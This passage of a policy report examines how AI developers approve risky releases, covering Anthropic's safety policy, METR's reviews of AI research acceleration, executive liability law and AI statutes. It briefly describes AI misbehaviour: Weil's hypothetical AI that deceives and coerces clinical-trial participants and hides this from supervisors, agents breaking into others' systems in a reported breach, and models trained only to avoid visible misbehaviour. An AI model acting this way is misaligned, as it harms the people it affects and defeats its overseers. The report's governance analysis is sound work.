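3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with the comments. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.
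4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT.

The second step only informs the decision, so approval depends entirely on the third, which requires two sign-offs. The second sign-off helps if the person giving it is willing to refuse. The current RSO, Sam McCandlish, co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. This may make it easier for him to disagree with Amodei, but as co-founders both men also have a large stake in the company's success.

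The RSO's other duties make the post unusually powerful. The RSO approves particular releases, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of violations, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. This makes it clear who is responsible, which was difficult to tell at OpenAI. But if the RSO misjudges a risk, the mistake is likely to affect the approval, the interpretation of the policy and its next revision. Anthropic guards against this a little by letting employees report violations to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the RSO.

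The fourth step is stronger than it looks. Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, receive the staff's criticisms without having to ask for them. At least 200 Anthropic employees also receive the full report. If Amodei and McCandlish approved a report over serious objections, many people would know.

However, they would often find out late. A Risk Report covers models that are already in use, and Anthropic does not publish one with each release. If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The explanation can be due up to six months later, so this is accountability after the event, as Bovens defined it.

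The procedure changes when Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to its competitors. The company might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but that its models add little to it because rivals would release similar ones anyway. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

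This requirement is a real safeguard, and it is sensibly placed, because every company in a race can argue that its own contribution to the risk is small, and all of them can be right while the total keeps growing. But it applies only if somebody decides that the comparison plays a major role, and the policy leaves its interpretation to the RSO. The two executives could also avoid asking permission by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms, for which they need nobody's approval.

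Amodei and McCandlish can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. The LTBT cannot veto changes. Since April 2026, however, it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

The LTBT's main influence comes from choosing directors. The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), reported from the company's October filing for a stock market listing that the trust will appoint a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of shareholder votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. OpenAI's directors found out in 2023 that staff and investors could reverse the dismissal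 of a chief executive. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's own documents already show that its trustees could be overruled in a similar way.

### Risk owners at other companies

Few developers go even this far in saying who is responsible. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on criteria that included risk ownership, meaning whether a company has made somebody clearly responsible for managing each main risk. Microsoft scored 75%, Anthropic and NVIDIA scored 50%, and most of the others scored 25% or less.

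The score measures what a company has written down, so a developer could earn full marks for naming an owner who never refuses anything, and few marks if its framework doesn't mention a conscientious one. Anthropic's 50% is for version 2.2, since the scoring came before the rewrite. Anthropic probably earned much of that score for having the RSO post, and may have lost marks because one officer is responsible for the whole policy, rather than each risk having its own owner.

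Even with these limits, the low scores weaken the case for relying on personal accountability. A company can easily write down who is responsible for each risk, but most had not clearly done so. At those companies, a leader's accountability could hardly replace a procedural safeguard, because outsiders would not know whom to hold to account.

### The dispute over hard commitments

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and an early advocate of safety frameworks, defended version 3 by arguing that hard commitments had distorted incentives. If crossing a threshold obliges a company to install safeguards it does not yet know how to build, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. The people who write the next threshold have a reason to set it where the company can comfortably comply, and the safety staff spend their time satisfying the wording of the rule instead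 of working on a larger risk.

Anthropic's own history of the policy offers some support for this. The first version required tests every three months, and the company later reported that this schedule led its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. A more serious case came on February 10, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The incentive Karnofsky described is hard to avoid when a judgement is that subjective and one of the two answers is burdensome.

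The research organisation GovAI cautiously agreed. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it warns that Risk Reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself, and that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Karnofsky diagnoses the problem well, but his case for the remedy is weaker. The incentive existed because Anthropic wrote the thresholds, judged its own models against them and faced the consequences of crossing them. Removing those consequences is one way to make the judgments more honest, but another way is to have someone else judge the models, which would have kept the gate in place.

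Critics reply that a commitment does not bind a company that can revise it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading lab would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count.

Anthropic's revisions lend his argument some support. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It also replaced the policy's central commitment two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out that a threshold had been reached. Anthropic gave reasons each time, and some were good, since the three-day delay endangered nobody. But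 when it eased a requirement, it was easing one that it would otherwise have had to meet itself.

Still, a rule that its author can revise binds somewhat, because revising it slows a leader down and leaves a record of what changed. To change its old rule, Anthropic had to get a board vote, publish the new text and accept criticism for it. The hypothetical chief executive who announced that she would take responsibility didn't have to do any of this.

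The critics' point also applies to version 3, because the board could remove its promises of outside review with a single vote. Anthropic could make all its promises firmer without giving up much, for example by requiring the LTBT's consent to any weakening or by delaying revisions for several months. At present a revision can take effect on the day the public first sees it.

### The August report and a factor of two

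The most consequential threshold in version 3 concerns the automation of AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner by speeding up AI development. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause.

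Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If better methods and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means making two years of gains in one, or an 81-fold gain.

On July 8, Anthropic narrowed this definition to exclude the case in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing down, since such progress would not be accelerating. The reasoning is sound, and the change probably did not affect what followed. But two executives whose approval depends on a threshold had proposed a new definition of it one week before July 15, the date of the models in the next Risk Report.

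Anthropic published that report in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarised its 186 pages from a security specialist's point of view. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests. It also disclosed a gap in its ASL-3 screening software that it had missed for eleven months, so a firm promise with a named officer in charge of it had not ensured that somebody checked.

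Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate in that version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

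Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best guess but omitted what readers most needed to know, which was how close that guess was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

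This is awkward for Karnofsky's argument. Version 3 no longer required Anthropic to hold back a model that crossed the line, so the incentive to stay below it should have been much weaker, yet the public wording still favored the convenient conclusion. It is also awkward for the company's internal accountability. Under the policy, the board, the trustees and at least 200 employees should have received the full report, but it was outside readers who told the public about the difference.

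METR also estimated the pace itself. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

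The range was wide enough that honest people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it had. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

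Anthropic kept the threshold and admitted to crossing it, contrary to Mowshowitz's prediction. The admission was easier because METR had published its findings five days earlier and because crossing the threshold obliged Anthropic to do fairly little. The admission also appeared in a document that investors rely on, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits. That legal risk may have encouraged candour, but the timing fits equally well with METR's publication having prompted the admission.

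By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. The policy therefore treats the company's own goal as a warning, and the two executives who judge the warning are also responsible for reaching the goal.

### What outside reviewers can publish and what they cannot stop

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the LTBT can each declare that the second condition holds. The first condition could be disputed, because Anthropic based its November statement on models it expects to build and could argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold. The LTBT can prevent this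 dispute by requesting a review.

The reviewers would see nearly all of the report, because Anthropic may remove only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Anthropic must send it to them within a week of sending it to the board and the LTBT. It asks them to publish their comments within thirty days, including their opinion of what the company has hidden from the public. They may criticise Anthropic freely but cannot reveal confidential information. However, Amodei and McCandlish approve the report before the reviewers read it.

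An earlier review shows how much the order matters. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any important field. It found the evidence inadequate, since Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone. It accepted the claim because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. A gate is supposed to provide assurance before release, but here the assurance came partly from releasing the model and seeing nothing go wrong.

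Since October 2026, outsiders have also worked inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

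A company's power to redact an outside review can matter more than its power to block it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the review entirely, but Anthropic removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions but had to leave out most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern given the subject. METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it.

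McCandlish responded in public. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check, and defended them as commercially sensitive. He explained a contested decision under his own name, which nobody at OpenAI did for the choice to resume testing in July. But he could also decide how much of the evidence his critics saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would put the decision before a forum that can demand documents.

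Some critics doubt that METR is suited to the role. In September Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers exclude people with a financial interest, a family or romantic tie, or a shared home, but not friends.

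The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is weaker since November, when METR contradicted the company's public account on the point that mattered most. Gyges is right about authority, though. The six evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release, and neither can an external reviewer or the 200 employees who read the full report. The LTBT can refuse its approval only when Anthropic's case relies on its competitors. Otherwise, the policy leaves the decision with Amodei and McCandlish.

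Anthropic does not think trust in leaders is always enough. It recommends that developers restrict what their own staff, "up to and including the company’s CEO", can do with models that can automate AI research. This recommendation concerns misuse of a model, not the decision to release one, and Anthropic has not committed to following it unilaterally.

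## What liability does to a leader's caution

Amodei and McCandlish approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, and Altman or his designee approves OpenAI's releases. People who would rely on leaders like these instead of procedural safeguards usually point to what the leaders stand to lose if they are wrong. Economists have studied since the 1970s how the threat of paying for harm affects the care people take, and their basic model shows fairly precisely where the threat fails.

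### The model of deterrence

Let x be the amount that somebody spends on care, for example on testing an AI model before release. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and let H be the harm an accident would do. The cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

The best level of care minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce the expected harm by exactly one dollar. A party that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so self-interest leads it to the same level of care.

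A party that can pay only W faces a different sum:

x + p(x)·min(H, W)

If a party's wealth is less than the harm from an accident, the party behaves as if the accident were smaller than it is. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would cost $30,000.

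The loss of care depends on how quickly spending on precautions reduces the risk. Suppose that doubling the spending always halves the risk. The best level of spending for a decision-maker then rises with the square root of the amount they stand to lose, so care falls more slowly than the ability to pay. A company that could pay for 5% of the harm would spend about 22% of what society would want, and a person who could pay for 0.1% would spend about 3%.

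Shavell distinguished between doing a risky thing carelessly and doing something too risky to do at all. He imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it could never lose more than its assets. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it trains a model whose risks exceed its benefits even after all sensible tests.

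The legal rule also affects how much care a party takes. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. A party with limited assets therefore has a stronger reason to take the required care under negligence, because doing so removes its liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. But a negligence rule does nothing to discourage an activity that is too dangerous even when people do it carefully.

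### A $100 million test programme

Suppose an AI company could spend $100 million on a test programme before releasing a model. The programme would cut the chance that the model causes $1 trillion of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a reduction of 0.0009. The programme's value to each party is that reduction multiplied by the amount the party can lose.

| Party | Most it can lose | Value of the programme |
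|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $900 million |
| The company | $50 billion | $45 million |
| An executive | $1 billion | $0.9 million |

The programme would cost $100 million, and society would gain nine times that amount. But the company would save only $45 million in expected losses, so it would refuse to pay for the programme if it cared only about money.

Under strict liability, the programme would pay for itself only if the company had at least about $111 billion to lose. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $100 billion if a court would treat skipping the programme as careless, because a company that ran it would owe nothing after an accident. The largest developers may exceed both thresholds, since investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. But even they may have too little incentive to take the next precaution. If another $40 million would halve the remaining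 risk, society would gain $50 million, but a company with $500 billion to lose would gain only $25 million, less than the precaution would cost.

The executive bears the programme's cost only through the value of her shares. If she owns 2% of the company, she loses about $2 million and has a financial reason to refuse. If she owns 0.5%, she loses half a million, and the threat to her fortune is enough to make her approve. Personal liability can therefore influence a salaried executive more than the table suggests. It adds least for founders, whose fortunes are mostly shares in the company, because a catastrophe that bankrupted the company would make those shares worthless anyway.

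### Prison, conscience and mistaken confidence

Leaders can face prison and disgrace as well as financial loss. Shavell suggested criminal penalties as a remedy because prison works even on people who have no money left to pay, although it is expensive for society to impose. Disgrace does not depend on wealth either. If the executive regarded prison and disgrace together as ten times worse than losing her $1 billion, the programme would be worth about $9 million to her, which is more than her share of its cost unless she owned over 9% of the company. Some leaders even risk their lives, like the chief executive who died in his own submersible, the Titan.

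Unlike the threat of punishment, a leader's conscience can motivate her more as the potential harm grows. If she cares about strangers, she counts their losses as well as her own, and may approve the programme even if she faces no punishment. But a legislature can't make a leader care about strangers, and a board can't easily check whether she does.

Other factors that the table omits weaken deterrence. It assumes that whoever causes the harm always pays for it. If victims could trace the harm and prove their case only half the time, the programme would be worth $22.5 million to the company. Proof could be harder still if terrorists made a biological weapon with a model's help, since they would also have used textbooks, laboratory equipment and perhaps a rival's model. US courts traditionally require victims to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so a company whose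 model had a 40% chance of being the cause would usually pay nothing.

The most important omission is that leaders act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the executive believes that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and that the programme would cut it to 1 in a million. Even if she personally had $1 trillion to lose, the programme's expected saving to her would, in her estimate, be only $9 million, so she would refuse to pay $100 million for it.

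The invented chief executive from the start of the report thinks the failed test exaggerates the danger. A larger penalty makes her more careful about the risks she believes in. It may also give her a reason to check her beliefs, which is roughly what Tsetis expects of leaders who face personal consequences. But a firm rule that the model must pass the test would stop the release whether or not she changed her mind.

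### When rules set in advance do better

Shavell compared liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published the following year. He identified four considerations:

1. If companies know more than the authorities about the risks and the possible precautions, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. If the authorities know as much or more, rules become more attractive.
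2. If companies could not pay for the harm they may cause, rules are better.
3. If companies could escape being sued, for instance because nobody can tell who caused the harm, rules are again better.
4. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts have nothing to do until harm occurs. Rules do best where officials can check compliance cheaply.

Developers may be unable to pay for the harm from an AI catastrophe, or may escape a lawsuit. Both are reasons to prefer rules to liability for catastrophic risks. But developers also know much more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability.

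The cost saving is less attractive than it looks. Shavell (2012) pointed out that courts examine a company's care only after harm, whereas regulators normally check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. Courts can therefore examine each case in more detail. But if each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, courts would never examine about 999 of every 1,000 releases, and they would examine the remaining one too late to prevent the harm.

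In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and rules together is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they lack knowledge, and companies take too little care under liability because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both helps because each covers some of the other's failures.

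Shavell was writing about rules made by the state, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of their safeguards themselves. This weakens the best argument for liability, since a company that designs its own tests doesn't lack information the way a regulator does. But the company can also waive those tests, a problem Shavell's regulators did not have.

### How US corporate law shields executives

If executives could pay any penalty and bargain freely with their employers, it would hardly matter whether the law fined the company or the executive. A company that wanted an executive to take a risk would pay her enough to cover the expected fine. Executives can't cover the damages from a catastrophe, but in ordinary lawsuits US corporate law makes it easy to shift their liability to the company. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets most of their leaders'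 duties to the company.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, judges won't second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly. A chief executive who read her safety team's objections, thought about them and released the model anyway would have a good chance of satisfying this test.

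Delaware added a further protection, called exculpation, after its highest court held directors personally liable in Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985). The directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without properly investigating its value. In 1986, the legislature allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions. In 2022, it extended the option to senior officers, except for claims brought by the company or on its behalf. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law.

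When someone outside the company sues an executive, the company can usually indemnify her by paying her legal costs and any judgment or settlement, provided she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was not harming the company's interests. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, it can normally pay only her legal costs, because otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of what the company cannot pay. These policies typically exclude proven fraud and often exclude claims for bodily injury, which the company's other insurance is supposed to cover.

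An executive whose insurer will pay has less reason to fear a lawsuit. Shavell noted in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that the sale of liability insurance met early resistance because of worry that it might undermine the law's effect.

The business judgment rule and exculpation do not protect an executive from lawsuits by people outside the company. If she personally takes part in a wrongful act, anyone it injures can sue her as well as the company. But victims will usually prefer to sue the company, which has more money, and they must still prove negligence and causation. Outsiders also cannot enforce the public missions that OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted as public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue directors for failing to balance those missions against profit.

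### Where the shield ends

Directors can be personally liable if they fail to oversee the company. In the Caremark case of 1996, a Delaware court wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. Later courts held that directors violate this duty only if they make no attempt to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Courts treat this as bad faith, so a company's charter cannot shield directors from damages for it.

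Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over directors' failure to oversee a company, but Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made them somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and managers had received warnings that never reached the directors. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers handled the details. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and the board itself had to make some effort to monitor it.

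An AI company's board that never discussed catastrophic risk would be similarly exposed, at least where the risk involved breaking a law. OpenAI and Anthropic have committees, reports and procedures for escalating problems, so a shareholder would have to show that directors knowingly disregarded the warnings. The law therefore uses personal liability to make directors set up procedures rather than to replace them. One awkward side effect is that directors can't be held liable for knowingly disregarding a warning that never reached them.

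In January 2023 a Delaware court ruled that corporate officers, like directors, have oversight duties. Shareholders had accused McDonald's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The court held that officers must gather information within their own areas, respond to serious warning signs and report them upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company. The duty would thus cover the head of an AI safety team who kept quiet about an alarming test. Within weeks, however, the court dismissed the whole suit. It dismissed the claim against the officer because that claim belonged to McDonald's, and the shareholders had not shown that the company's board was too compromised to decide whether to bring it.

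Directors may pay nothing even when a court lets a claim against them proceed. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a Delaware court allowed an oversight suit against the company's directors to go ahead. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

The strongest exception comes from criminal law. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. The company pleaded guilty to violating federal food law. Park went to trial, arguing that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in United States v. Park (1975). Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors must prove that an executive had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and did not, but they do not need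 to prove that she intended it or even knew of it. She can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent or correct it.

Park paid a fine of $250, but later defendants have gone to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for the owner and the chief operating officer of Quality Egg, whose eggs had caused a large salmonella outbreak. The doctrine also applies to dietary supplements, and may be one reason Tsetis lost sleep when he ran Nutrafol.

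The Park doctrine avoids several weaknesses of ordinary liability. An executive cannot pass a prison sentence to an insurer, and delegating the work is not enough to protect her. Prosecutors need not wait for anyone to fall ill, since keeping food in a filthy warehouse is already a crime. But the doctrine works because food law sets fairly definite standards. A similar law for AI would need similar standards, perhaps a required test or a minimum level of security. It would then threaten executives with punishment for skipping a procedural safeguard, so it would reinforce the safeguard, not replace it.

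### Whom the AI laws hold responsible

The main laws on advanced AI place their duties on companies. Most of the requirements in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an executive to sign anything, and it does not penalize the person who decided to ignore the framework.

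If the company in the example promised its $100 million test programme and then skipped it, it would save a hundred times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. An executive could still face some personal liability under Delaware law, because a company's charter does not shield executives who knowingly make the company break the law. But only the company, or shareholders acting for it, could sue, and they might have profited from skipping the tests.

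California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance and have a senior officer sign an annual statement about it. Financial regulation similarly uses executive certifications and named managers.

Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to SB 53. She signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will supervise them. Penalties fall on the developer, as in California, and are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill lawmakers first passed.

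The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about who is responsible. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. They can do this by having a board committee or another independent body oversee the risks, and by making the executives who run research or product development responsible for managing them. An executive who does not run those businesses supports and monitors that work, and an internal or external auditor checks whether it is effective. Unlike Altman's final say or Amodei's joint approval, this arrangement separates the person who wants to release a model from the person who monitors the risk.

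These assignments of responsibility are internal, though. Under these provisions, the European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot fine the responsible executive. OpenAI responded to the Californian and European requirements by assigning responsibility to two of its companies.

A European fine could nevertheless change a company's calculation. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be $900 million. The developer would have a financial reason to run the $100 million programme if skipping it carried more than a one-in-nine chance of that fine. The Commission could impose the fine before a catastrophe happened, and the company could afford to pay it. The fine works better than ordinary liability because it is tied to a duty the company must perform in advance.

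### Strict liability

After the Hugging Face breach, American politicians and lawyers returned to the idea of strict liability for AI developers. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compared it to the rule for a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injuries the animal causes. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argued that AI fits the category of activities, such as blasting, that American courts already subject to strict liability because they remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. A court might hesitate to agree, partly because the category normally excludes activities in common use. More than a billion people use AI, although only a few companies train the most capable models.

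Senator Josh Hawley, who held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, 2026, summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The bill he had announced the day before the hearing was narrower than the strict liability this phrase suggests. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence or strict liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced legislation.

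Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability for developers. He told them that criminal law has a place, but that hacking statutes often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and nobody at the company wanted it to, prosecutors may struggle to prove that anyone had intent.

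Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove what careful AI development looks like, which is an advantage when experts disagree. Companies also have a reason to look for new precautions, because following standard practice no longer protects them. But strict liability doesn't give companies more assets to lose, and in the example it raised the amount a company must have at stake before it would run the test programme. Kahn reported other objections, including that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, whose developers can't control what others do with their models.

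Some supporters of liability treat it as an alternative to regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objected to what he saw as a growing tendency on the libertarian right to use this as an argument against rules. He was right that the case for liability doesn't count against rules, as Shavell's analysis had already shown. But he went too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation, since it can deter ordinary harms that companies can afford to pay for.

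On September 29, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Liu reported that the group is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would be closer to a rule, forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Punitive damages for near misses

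Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most developed case for relying mainly on liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that liability under current US law is inadequate, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes whose victims nobody could compensate. He proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong.

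*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add this sum as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. The company can probably pay $2 billion but could never pay $1 trillion.

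This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, because it replaces a debt that no court could collect with a collectible one. It also gives companies a reason to care about incidents that did little damage but warned of worse. The Hugging Face breach is an obvious candidate, since Porcaro described the known loss of data as fairly benign, but a jury could consider how much worse the same behaviour might have been elsewhere.

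Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also wrote in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual harm would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the harm. He thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the malice or recklessness requirement, but a state cannot override a constitutional limit.

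The jury also has to estimate the 0.2%, and if it chose 0.02% instead, the award would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty in deciding how strict to be, and that a jury is better placed because it has seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect caution from a leader, who has to predict the jury's estimate before any harm occurs and may expect a low one.

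Full deterrence would require an even larger award. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments produced a near miss that led to a successful lawsuit, a $2 billion award would give the company an expected payment of $200 million per deployment. The jury would have to award $20 billion to raise the expected payment to $2 billion, and at some point the company would be judgment-proof again.

Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if catastrophes come without warning, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. Companies might, for example, train their models to avoid visible misbehavior without making them less dangerous in a serious crisis. Courts could limit this by reserving the largest awards for near misses that closely resemble the feared catastrophe. The scheme could also encourage companies to publish less about their mistakes. OpenAI's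 published account of its missed warnings, for example, would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff seeking $2 billion.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would combine strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance, a scheme he was still presenting in February 2026 (Harvard, 2026). Developers would have to carry more cover for more dangerous models. This requirement addresses a leader's mistaken confidence, which a larger penalty would not. If she underestimated the risk, she would have to persuade an insurer that she was right, and she would pay through the premium as soon as she released the model, not years later in court.

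Shavell showed that compulsory insurance leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and adjust the premium. If they can't, a fully insured company may take less care than an uninsured one, because it no longer has its own assets at risk. He imagined a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. It might cut back on inspections and staff training that the insurer couldn't monitor, whereas without the policy it would worry about losing its $200 million. He reached the same conclusion about insurers' ability to observe care in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets avoids that problem, but may exclude smaller companies whose work is worth its risks.

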